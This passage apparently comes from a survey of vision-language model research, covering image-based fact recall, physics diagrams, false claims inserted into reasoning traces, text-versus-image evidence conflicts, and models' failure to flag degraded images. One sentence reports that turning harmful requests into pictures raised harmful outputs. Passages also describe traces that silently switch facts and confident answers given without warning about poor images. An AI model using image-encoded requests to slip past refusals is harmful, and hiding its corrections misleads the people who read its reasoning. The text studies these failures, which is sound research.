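| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Across all 14 models, the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points when the subject was shown and 3.9 when it was named. About half of the gain with pictures therefore seems to come from reasoning in steps generally. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 8 points higher than its original language model. Better access to that model's knowledge can't explain this lead. Qwen2.5-VL 7B may have learned new facts in its later training, or used clues in the pictures.

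Part of the original loss may also come from asking a question with two steps instead of one. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large text models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly from memory, although they knew every fact involved. A fairer text version of the question about Robin Williams would describe him without naming him, for example as the star of *Mrs. Doubtfire*. If models did as badly on that version as on the photograph, the picture would not be the main problem.

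All the vision-language models in these recall experiments date from early 2025 or before. Newer models that write a reasoning trace by default may name the subject without prompting, so their loss could be much smaller.

### Moving a physics problem into the picture

Physics problems make it possible to move information from text into a picture one piece at a time. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, made four versions of each of 1,000 problems. A circuit problem, for example, could look like this:

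- Level 1: the text describes a 12-volt battery in series with a 4-ohm resistor and a parallel pair of 8-ohm resistors, and asks for the current. (The answer is 1.5 amps.)
- Level 2: a diagram shows how the parts connect, while the text still gives the values.
- Level 3: the values appear as labels in the diagram.
- Level 4: a single image contains the labelled diagram and the rest of the problem in handwriting.

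Levels 2 and 3 require joint inference from the text and the diagram. Level 1 has no picture, and level 4 has no separate text. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step:

A₁ − A₄ = (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) + (A₃ − A₄)

where A is the accuracy at each level. For GPT-5.4, the total of 14.4 points splits into 3.3, 8.3 and 2.8. These are results for five of the 15 models, with the average for all 15 and the scores of a group of Chinese high-school students. An asterisk marks scores from a subset of 200 problems; the others used the remaining 800.

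| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Right at all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7* | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45.0% | 34.8% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.9% | 33.5% | 23.9% | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
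| Students* | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

On average, the models' scores fell most when the values moved into the diagram. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reading each value and connecting it to the right part of the system. The scores don't show which of these tasks failed, because a model that reads "8" as "3" and one that assigns the 8 ohms to the wrong resistor both get the problem wrong. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell almost as much at the final step, the change to a handwritten image (10 points, compared with 10.5). The students did slightly better with diagrams than without them, so the diagrams were clear enough to use.

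The researchers also did a separate analysis of the problems that a model had solved as text. GPT-5.4 solved 64.8% of these at level 4, which the researchers take as evidence that models fail problems they have already shown they can solve. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. Based on the published percentages, GPT-5.4 failed about 190 of the 539 problems at level 4 that it had solved as text, but solved about 75 that it had missed as text. At level 2, it failed about 110 that it had solved as text and solved 84 that it had missed.

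Higher scores after training on physics problems with pictures do not necessarily mean that a model has learned to use the pictures. Xiang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could improve accuracy on ordinary test problems even when they masked every training picture. Their further tests suggest that the models picked up patterns in the problems' wording and format.

### Turning the figure into words

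*Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (Kwak, Jo et al., 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition based on these problems. For a level 4 problem, Gemini 3.5 Flash separates the writing from the diagram and transcribes the writing. It then describes the diagram in prose and redraws it as SVG, a format that lists lines, shapes and labels as text. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve the resulting problem independently. If no two agree, another step removes solutions that seem unreliable, and the three models try again.

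In one problem, a coil rotates in a magnetic field that covers only half of it, and only the figure shows this. Given the original image, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the field as covering the whole coil and calculated a peak of 40 volts instead of 20. With the prose description added, all three models accounted for the partial coverage and chose the right answer.

Accuracy on the 200 public level 4 problems rose as the researchers added these aids:

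| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 54.0% |
| Text description without the image | 71.0% |
| Text description and image | 73.5% |
| Transcription, redrawn figure and image | 76.5% |
| Separate transcription of the writing, description and redrawn figure | 77.5% |

The gain of 23.5 points may not come from the aids alone. The researchers say they kept the problem-solving method fixed, but they also give 54.0% as the score for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. If the first row is that attempt, some of the gain comes from using three models, which also helped on the text-only problems. A separate comparison on 149 problems found a much smaller difference. It used the answers on which levels 1 and 2 agreed as a reference, and 112 answers matched with the text description, compared with 106 with the original image.

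The results on the competition's private problems are better evidence that the full system works. It scored 74.5% at level 1 and 71.3% at level 4, where the whole problem was in the picture, a drop of only about 3 points. Each level had 800 problems. None of the systems in these physics tests used GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 to solve the problems.

Like other methods that first put a picture into words, this one works only if the description includes the detail needed to answer the question. In an everyday scene, that may be a detail descriptions normally leave out.

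### Jokes that depend on the picture

In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 1,000 absurd or humorous clips from social media. In one clip, an artist holds a sheet of paper upright, looks at the sitter, and turns the paper sideways. The joke is that the sitter is too wide for an upright portrait. None of the systems mentioned the turn. The longest answer, from MiniCPM-o 2.6, described the easel, the background and the colour of the shirts.

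The systems were open models that accept video and sound. Qwen3-Omni counts as two because the researchers tested it with and without reasoning. Each system had to explain the point of every clip, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether the explanation meant the same as one written by people. The best system, Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, succeeded on 61.4% of the clips.

People had marked which parts of each clip were necessary to understand it. The picture was necessary in 235 clips, nearly always together with speech, other sounds or on-screen text. All eight systems did worse on these clips than on the other 765, by 2 to 18 points. The judge rated 100.0% of human explanations correct on the clips that needed the picture and 99.6% on the rest. With Qwen3-Omni as a second judge, the systems scored 14 to 24 points lower on the clips that needed the picture, while people scored almost the same on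 both sets.

This human control makes it unlikely that the clips were simply too ambiguous. But it can't show that both groups were equally easy for people, because scores this close to 100% leave almost no room for a difference. The scores are also high partly because five annotators watched every candidate clip and discussed its meaning, and the researchers dropped any clip whose meaning the annotators couldn't agree on.

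Many of the clips did not require the picture. Qwen3-Omni's explanations earned an average of 4.00 out of 12 points when it had only automatic transcripts of the speech and on-screen text. That is 80% of the 4.98 points it earned without reasoning when it had the full video. On the 37 clips that needed both on-screen text and the picture, it averaged only 0.95 points with the transcripts, compared with 3.38 with the video.

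## When the words and the picture disagree

A floor plan and the regulations printed under it are both correct, so a model only has to combine them, but sometimes the words contradict the picture. The false words can be the model's own, because many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer. If the trace describes a pair of black shorts as blue, the model can still use the picture to correct the mistake. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, November 2026) tested whether models do this.

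### A false sentence in the reasoning trace

One of their questions asks for the colour of a tennis player's shorts, which are black. The researchers opened the model's reasoning trace with one of three sentences and let the model continue from there:

- False: "The tennis player's shorts are blue."
- True: "The tennis player's shorts are black."
- Neutral: "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."

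In a fourth run, the researchers inserted no sentence. They tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on 3,000 items. A thousand are questions about photographs, mostly about colours. Another thousand are about charts, where the false sentence misstates one plotted value. The rest are maths problems shown as images of printed text, where the false sentence misstates one of the quantities.

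For each model, the researchers kept only the items it answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with the true one. Over these items they calculated

recovery = correct answers after the false sentence / all items kept

adoption = answers that the false sentence implies / all items kept

The two can add up to less than 100%, since a model may give some other answer or run out of space. The averages for the ten models were:

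| Items | Correct after neutral sentence | Recovery | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Maths problems | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

The neutral sentence shows that inserting text does little harm by itself. Some of the remaining loss is probably ordinary variation, because each model answered only once per condition. The models differed widely after the false sentence. On photographs, Gemma 4 26B recovered in 84.0% of cases and ERNIE-4.5-VL in 16.2%.

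Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain the failures. Average recovery was only 47.5% on photographs where the model had given its unaided answer a probability of at least 0.99, although some models had only a few dozen such items. On the 544 photograph questions that all ten models could solve, average recovery was 56.5%. Recovery improved with model size, but unevenly. In the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 14% with 2 billion parameters, 37% with both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion.

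Lyu and colleagues suggest that charts and maths problems are easier because a false value clashes with the printed one and often leads to an odd result, whereas blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. The maths problems also come from a test published in 2021, so the models may have memorised some of the answers.

Small changes in wording made a large difference. When the researchers began the false sentence with "Looking at the image" on a quarter of the items, average recovery fell from 47% to 34% on photographs and from 81% to 56% on maths problems. In one problem, the picture shows the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ and the false sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B correctly answered 4 when given the plain version, but used the false exponent and answered 5 when the sentence began with "Looking at the image".

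The researchers also moved the false sentence from the trace to the user's message. Kimi-VL's recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma's fell from 84% to 37%. How well a model resists a false claim in its own trace may therefore not predict how well it resists the same claim from a user.

### Checking against a picture and against text

To find out whether the models trust any sentence in their trace or have particular trouble checking it against a picture, Lyu and colleagues replaced each picture with text. A photograph became a description of the scene, a chart became a table of its data, and a maths problem became the typed original. The false sentence stayed the same. On items that a model could solve in both forms, average recovery was:

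| Items | From the picture | From text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50.1% | 85.7% | 35.5 points |
| Charts | 69.5% | 78.7% | 9.2 points |
| Maths problems | 78.2% | 86.9% | 8.6 points |

Nine of the ten models recovered more often from the description than from the photograph. Qwen3.6-35B was the exception, recovering in 59% of cases from photographs and 52% from descriptions. It also did better with charts than with tables. In one published example, the question is about the length of a boy's hair, which is short, and the false sentence calls it long. Given the photograph, Qwen3.6-35B located the hair, examined it and answered correctly. Given a description that begins "A short-haired blond skateboarder", it stopped reasoning right after the false sentence and answered "long". If this example is typical, the model may do worse with text because it stops reasoning too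 early.

The description leaves the model less to do than the photograph does. It already contains the words "black shorts", so the model only has to notice that two phrases conflict. With the photograph, the model must first work out the colour. The researchers also had to add a clause stating the relevant fact to 110 of the 500 descriptions they checked. The difference between photograph and description was 49 points on those items and 31 on the other 390.

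The maths problems give a cleaner comparison because the picture and the typed version contain the same words. Most of the average difference on these problems comes from MiMo-VL-7B (29.5 points) and ERNIE-4.5-VL (25.9 points), while the other eight models average less than 4 points. The large difference on photographs is therefore probably mostly because the model has to turn something visible into a fact that can contradict the sentence.

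### Attention to the right object

To test whether a false sentence reduces a model's attention to the picture, the researchers measured attention to the visual tokens over the first 100 tokens after the inserted sentence in four models. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and item type, they found no clear difference between traces that recovered and traces that adopted the false answer. In the other three, attention to the picture was 30% to 36% higher in the traces that recovered.

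Boxes marked the object in question in 159 photographs. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense inside the box as elsewhere when it adopted the false answer, and 3.8 times when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1. Both models attended to the right object, but weaker attention may still have contributed to InternVL3.5-8B's errors.

Attention to the shorts doesn't prove that the model has encoded their colour. The researchers trained a probe to read the true answer from the models' vectors at the end of the false sentence. The probe was right about 40% of the time for MiMo-VL-7B and 34% for InternVL3.5-8B. Guessing from the false answer alone would be right 29% of the time, and the researchers treat the InternVL3.5-8B result as no better than that. There is little sign, then, that InternVL3.5-8B had encoded the right answer at that point and failed to use it.

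The models rarely mention a conflict in their traces. Claude and Gemini each labelled a sample of 3,000 traces. Among those that ended in the false answer, Claude found the conflict mentioned in 2% and Gemini in 7%. Even when the models recovered, they explicitly corrected the false sentence in only 21% to 26% of cases. More often they used the true fact without mentioning the false one, so a reader would find two incompatible statements in the trace and no explanation.

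### Three remedies

Lyu and colleagues compared three ways to improve recovery. The first increases the model's attention to the picture while it writes. The second adds a sentence after the false one: "Let me check this condition against the image." The third fine-tunes the model on traces in which it checks the false sentence and finds the right answer. A control group trained on traces from the same items that began with the true sentence. Two models went through all three, with these recovery rates across photographs, charts and maths problems:

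| Remedy | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Doubled attention to the picture | 58.4% | 70.8% |
| Attention adjusted at each step | 58.6% | 75.0% |
| Added sentence about checking | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| Training on true sentences (control) | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Training on recoveries | 88.4% | 85.2% |

More attention hardly helped, as we would expect if the models were already attending to the right object. The added sentence raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, but on charts it lowered Qwen3.6-35B's recovery by 14.5 points. That model also got a fifth of the chart questions wrong when the inserted statement was true. In one case it confirmed that the statement matched the chart and answered "True", although the question asked for the difference between two values. Some of these errors may therefore come from answering the wrong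 question rather than from doubting a true statement.

Training on recoveries worked best. The models did almost as well when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", a phrase the training never used. They also kept over 93% of their correct answers when the first sentence was true, so they had not simply learned to reject it. For MiMo-VL-7B, however, the comparison with the control exaggerates the benefit, because the control version ran out of space on 230 of 750 items, up from 48 before training. Training on recoveries added 26 points compared with the control, but 15 compared with the original model.

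### Errors that models make themselves

The inserted sentence gives every model the same false claim at the same point. A model's own errors can appear anywhere in the trace, are in wording the model generated, and are probably more common when the picture is hard to interpret.

Researchers can make a model's own reasoning false by changing the picture after the model has written it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports that models in such an experiment often claimed to check the picture again but continued from what they had written. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a much larger model than any that Lyu and colleagues tested, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. When the user explicitly asked the models to look again, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so they could still read the new picture.

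Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested 16 models on 800 pairs of similar pictures from that study. They kept only the pairs where a model could solve both pictures separately. After the model wrote its reasoning for one picture, the researchers showed it the other, left the reasoning in place and added a sentence about checking the figure again. On average, the models gave the first picture's answer 78.8% of the time and the correct answer for the second 14.3% of the time.

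A whole argument in the model's own words therefore seems even harder to overturn than one inserted sentence. Removing the stated final answer made little difference on average. When the researchers deleted the sentences containing evidence, accuracy rose to 59.5%, while deleting the same amount of other text had almost no effect. But their automatic rule for identifying evidence is very broad. It counts any sentence that contains a number or one of dozens of words such as "line", "red" or "so", which means the other sentences are nearly all filler.

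These traces were correct for the first picture, so they are still not ordinary mistakes. In a smaller test, Fan and colleagues collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had actually got wrong. They asked each model to reconsider, either with its faulty reasoning still in place or with it removed:

| Model | Corrected with old reasoning | Corrected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
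| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

This is the best evidence that the inserted sentence imitates something real. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the correction rate by 18 to 26 points, less than the 44-point gap between the neutral and false sentences on photographs. But the models could correct only about half of these questions even without the old reasoning, so the rate had less room to fall. The relative effects are similar, since the old reasoning prevented 31% to 55% of the corrections and the false sentence prevented 47% of the correct answers. The models and questions differ, so the close match may be partly luck.

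The inserted sentence is probably more harmful than a typical error because of its position. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at different steps of five small models' reasoning about 100 short videos. They chose errors to which each model assigned a high probability. InternVL3-8B answered 42% of the questions correctly when the error named the wrong object in the first step, and 66% when it did so in the third. The researchers attribute the difference to the correct text that had accumulated by the third step, but a late error may also do less harm because fewer steps follow it. The rate of explicit correction stayed below 10% wherever the error was inserted.

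If old reasoning is the problem, another remedy is to hide it. Fan and colleagues had five Qwen models answer again while blocking all attention to their earlier reasoning. The share of old answers fell from 39.2% to 3.7%, but right answers rose only from 35.3% to 53.6%. Many of the new answers matched neither picture, perhaps partly because the researchers limited them to 256 tokens. Blocking also lost 18% of the answers that had been right without it, so it seems to discard useful reasoning as well as errors.

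### Evidence that contradicts learned knowledge

Words and pictures can also contradict what a model learned in training. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that did this, either as text or as a picture of the same text. They first asked each question five times without a passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer. For example, a model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia might get a passage that says the capital is Sydney.

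The questions came from two datasets. In NQ-Swap, the passages are real ones in which only the answer has changed. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a separate passage for each answer. The score compares how often a model follows the picture (P) with how often it follows the text (T):

gap = 100 × (P − T) / (P + T)

A positive gap means the model follows the picture more often. The model counts as following a passage only if it gives that passage's answer in all three attempts.

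On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed passages more often when they were shown as pictures than when they were given as text. The published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed about 53% of the ConflictQA passages as pictures but only 21% as text. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 41% and 30%. Most of the differences were much smaller, with a median of 2.7 percentage points on ConflictQA and 4.6 on NQ-Swap. The two LLaVA models followed text more often on both datasets.

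Following the passage is sometimes correct, because on some questions in the set the model's own answer was wrong and the passage was right. The gap measures how much the form of the evidence matters, and ideally it would be zero.

The researchers then supplied two conflicting passages together, one as text and one as a picture, both contradicting the model's own answer. These are the gaps for six models on ConflictQA:

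| Model | One passage | Both, picture first | Both, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.3 | −19.4 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 0.5 | −21.3 | 84.9 |
| OmniVinci | −1.8 | −64.7 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

The formula leaves out cases where the model followed neither passage. Claude followed neither more than half the time, so its gap of 79.4 corresponds to a difference of 34 percentage points when all cases are counted.

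Lee and colleagues call the preferred form essentially arbitrary, but there is a pattern in these results. Seven of the ten open models favoured whichever passage came second on ConflictQA, right before the question. The preference reversed with the order for eight of all 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. (The paper gives gaps of opposite sign for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on NQ-Swap, so the second count may be seven.)

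The dataset mattered too. OmniVinci's gaps on NQ-Swap were within 1 of zero in both orders. The researchers suggest that form matters more when the paired passages have less in common. With the answers masked, the two passages are identical in 97.9% of NQ-Swap pairs and in none of the ConflictQA pairs.

Misreading probably isn't the main cause, since the three small models the researchers tested could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly. How a model divides the picture seems to matter. When the researchers divided pictures for Qwen2.5-VL 7B the same way as for LLaVA, its gap with one passage went from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. They don't report how well the model could read the pictures after this change, so some of the shift may come from misreading.

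Instructions to consider both sources had mixed effects. With the picture first, they moved Qwen2.5-VL 7B's gap from −69 to −18 but raised GPT-5.4's from 2 to 71. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on conflicting evidence had more consistent effects. It reduced the gap from 74 to 52 with the text first and barely changed it with the picture first. The model also followed misleading pictures less often and reliable ones slightly more often, so it had not just learned to ignore pictures.

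The form of the input can also affect safety. In three open models, turning harmful requests into pictures raised the share of them that produced harmful content by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Two different conflicts

The two main studies test different kinds of conflict, so their results can differ without being inconsistent. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, evidence is more persuasive as text when it contradicts a sentence in the model's own reasoning trace. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, evidence is usually slightly more persuasive as a picture, but there it contradicts an answer that the model learned in training, and the trace contains no false statement.

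The pictures also differ, because a model must put the colour of black shorts in a photograph into words, whereas a picture of a passage already contains the words. The second study therefore doesn't show that models generally rely on the picture more than on what they learned in training. Most models described the five-legged animals as having four legs, which is clear evidence against that.

Lyu and colleagues' maths problems come closest to linking the two studies, since those pictures also contain printed text. Recovery was still somewhat better from typed problems, which suggests that the type of conflict matters as well as the type of picture. But no model appears in both studies, and neither includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. A direct test would give one model the same printed passage twice, once when it conflicts with a learned answer and once when it conflicts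 with a false sentence in the model's trace.

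## Finding the step that failed

One question in a set about wildlife photographs shows a temple tree frog and asks where in the world it lives. The answer is Taiwan. If a model answers "Brazil", the right remedy depends on whether the picture was too poor, or the model failed to recognize the frog, never learned where it lives, or knew the fact but didn't recall it from the picture.

### One question, several tests

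Vo and colleagues trace such errors with a decision tree, a sequence of tests in which each result determines which test comes next. They applied it to four open models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The questions came from PopVQA, the set about celebrities and other popular subjects, and from a set about plants and animals in iNaturalist photographs.

For the frog, the tests run as follows:

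1. Replace the photograph with a white canvas and ask the question. If any of the four models answers correctly, drop the question for all of them.
2. Show the photograph and ask whether the animal is a temple tree frog. Then ask the same question with three wrong names, drawn at random from the same broad group of animals. A model passes if it answers "yes" to the true name and "no" to all three others. If it fails, the outcome is "unknown entity".
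3. Ask the original question, "In which part of the world does this animal live?" If the model answers "Taiwan", the outcome is "success".
4. If the answer is wrong, ask where the temple tree frog lives, with the photograph still in view. A correct answer gives the outcome "known fact not recalled", and a wrong one "unknown fact".

The photographs in both sets are mostly clear, so the researchers had to create the poor ones. They took pictures that a model had recognized and applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and shrinking together, at four increasing strengths. At each strength, they asked the model about the true name again. They used the first version it no longer recognized as an example of a poor picture. The damage is the likely cause of the failure, because the same model had recognized the clean version.

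The wrong names reduce a model's chance of passing the recognition check with random "yes" or "no" answers to 1 in 16. But randomly chosen names may be too easy to reject. If the three others are a toad, a newt and a salamander, a model can pass by recognizing the animal only as some kind of tree frog. Its later error would then count as a problem with facts, although the model never identified the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass by recognizing the subject too broadly.

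### What went wrong most often

The largest class of failures involved facts the models didn't know. The ranges below cover the four models and exclude the artificially damaged pictures, because the researchers chose how many of those to include.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Known fact not recalled | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Unknown entity | 9–23% | 6–26% |
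| Success | at most 35% | at most 21% |

The success rates are low partly because of how the questions were selected. The white-canvas test removed every question that any of the models could guess, and the researchers also excluded yes-or-no questions. Together these filters cut the iNaturalist questions from 4,400 to 2,116.

Some of the facts counted as unknown may be grading errors. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. When the reference gave an animal's habitat as "rocks very high in the intertidal zone", it could easily have rejected "rocky shores" both times. The share of facts not recalled fits the evidence that recognition can come too late for recall, but some of it may be luck. The models got a second attempt only after a wrong answer, and any change from wrong to right counted as a failure of recall, even if it was a lucky guess.

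### Predicting the failure and choosing the help

Vo and colleagues then trained a probe for each decision in the tree. Each probe used the model's internal vectors from after the model had processed the picture and question but before it wrote an answer. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and roughly the percentage of positive cases for a random one.

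| Decision | Best source of the signal | Score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized or not | Last visual token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Poor picture or unknown entity | Last visual token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong after recognition | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown fact or fact not recalled | Last eight tokens of the prompt | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because every poor picture in this comparison contains artificial damage, while the unknown entities appear in the original photographs. The probe could succeed by detecting blur and noise, without detecting whether they caused the failure. The prediction of right and wrong answers is more useful. It beat the 56.2 scored by the best method that waited for the model's answer. The probe was barely better than chance at telling facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but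 didn't recall.

The predictions then determined what help each model received, and GPT-5 provided it:

- For a poor picture, GPT-5 generated a clearer version.
- For an unknown entity, it named the entity and described it in a sentence or two.
- For a fact not recalled, the model named the entity itself, and GPT-5 put that name into the question.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied one to three relevant facts about the entity that the model had named.

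Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points across the models and both sets of questions. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on iNaturalist.

Much of this gain probably reflects GPT-5's greater knowledge. Supplied facts made the largest contribution in most cases, and they can contain the answer. Even a short description of an unknown frog might mention Taiwan. The baseline was also no help, so the comparison doesn't show what choosing the right help adds. Giving facts from GPT-5 with every question might have worked about as well. Vo and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

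### Visual information that goes unused

The tree infers the failed step from a model's answers, while other studies use probes to look for it inside the model. An influential early example is *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks with simple shapes, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how many times two lines cross. Four commercial models of the time averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

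Crowding caused many of the errors. Claude 3 Sonnet counted pentagons correctly in 2% of pictures when they overlapped and 93% when they were well apart. Prior knowledge also contributed to errors. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more overlapping circles, it almost always answered "5", the number of rings in the Olympic logo.

The researchers trained probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5, to test whether the vision encoder had missed the shapes. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on the overlapping circles and crossing lines, and just as accurate on vectors taken after the connecting layer. The full models scored between 33% and 84%. The researchers conclude that the language model had the information but failed to turn it into the right words, so "blind" is a poor description of these two encoders.

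However, the probe for the circles was trained on 8,880 similar pictures, while the models had no such training. Better evidence that the language model matters comes from two versions of LLaVA-OneVision with the same encoder. The version with 72 billion parameters correctly identified which letter in a word had a red oval around it 46% of the time, while the 0.5-billion version scored no more than 16%.

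Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, went beyond probing and changed the model. They studied how well five models judge the quality of photographs: four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the small Gemma 4 E2B. Each model's rating is

score = ℓ(good) − ℓ(poor)

where ℓ is the raw value that the model assigns to a word as the next one in its answer. On KonIQ, a set of ordinary photographs that people have rated, the best probes of the vision encoder had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.90 to 0.92. Probes of the last language layer still reached 0.84 to 0.91, but the models' own ratings reached only 0.54 to 0.80. Most of the loss therefore comes at the very end, when the model chooses between "good" and "poor". Compared with people, the models gave too much weight to vivid colours and too little to sharpness.

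As a control, the researchers ran the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the smallest model's encoder. It reached only 0.56, so most of the signal came from what the encoder had learned. They then used 2,000 human ratings to rewrite a single unit in the last layer. The smallest model's correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and Gemma's from 0.57 to 0.79.

However, the repair doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions about quality, and on a set of artificially distorted pictures it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's correlation from 0.70 to 0.64.

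### Do models mention that a picture is poor?

A model asked about a disease or a sales figure has to notice poor image quality without being asked about it. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested this with brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used 200 images of each kind, half of them showing disease, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping. Strong versions of these changes were meant to make a diagnosis impossible. On average, the models flagged poor quality in only 19.4% of the strongly altered brain scans, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the X-rays.

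This part of the test used GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MedGemma, an open medical model. Their results varied widely. The older Claude version flagged 94.5% of brain scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. A rotated scan may still be readable, so failing to flag it isn't clearly a mistake.

The prompt also greatly affected how often the model flagged bad images. The newer Claude version flagged 62.9% of one set of badly distorted brain scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when the prompt asked just for a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A low rate can therefore mean that the model followed a prompt that didn't allow for a warning.

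Cheng and colleagues also tested 100 real photographs of the retina that ophthalmologists had labelled ungradable. MedGemma flagged 78% of them, the highest rate of any model. Even so, its accuracy fell by 41% relative to its starting level on photographs with milder defects that specialists could still interpret.

Charts gave a similar result. Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the false statement about each of 100 charts. They then damaged the charts in ten ways. At the stronger of two levels, the totals for each model's 1,000 answers were:

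| Model | Wrong if charts were clean | Wrong on damaged charts | Quality flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 432 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 240 | 371 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 297 | 25 |

At least 985 of the 1,100 wrong answers came without a warning. Since the models would have made about 660 errors on clean charts, the fairer comparison is between 115 warnings and the 440 or so extra errors. Nearly all the warnings were about blur. GPT-4o, for instance, never flagged noise, compression or pixelation. (For three kinds of damage, the published accuracy and number of warnings are identical for Claude and Gemini, so some of these figures may be copying errors.)

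When Shin and colleagues hid up to 7% of a chart, choosing labels and other important parts, the models' accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. The researchers report that the models often answered from what was still visible without mentioning that anything was missing. They call this overconfidence, but they didn't measure how confident the models were.

### Confident errors about lost details

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, did measure confidence, and in newer commercial models. They asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. One option was that the image didn't show enough detail to tell, and each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then sent each photograph again as a set of enlarged tiles. If a model was right with the tiles and wrong with the whole photograph, the detail had probably been lost when the service shrank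 the picture, or was too small to make out. In those cases, the models responded to the whole photograph as follows:

| Model | "Cannot tell" | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

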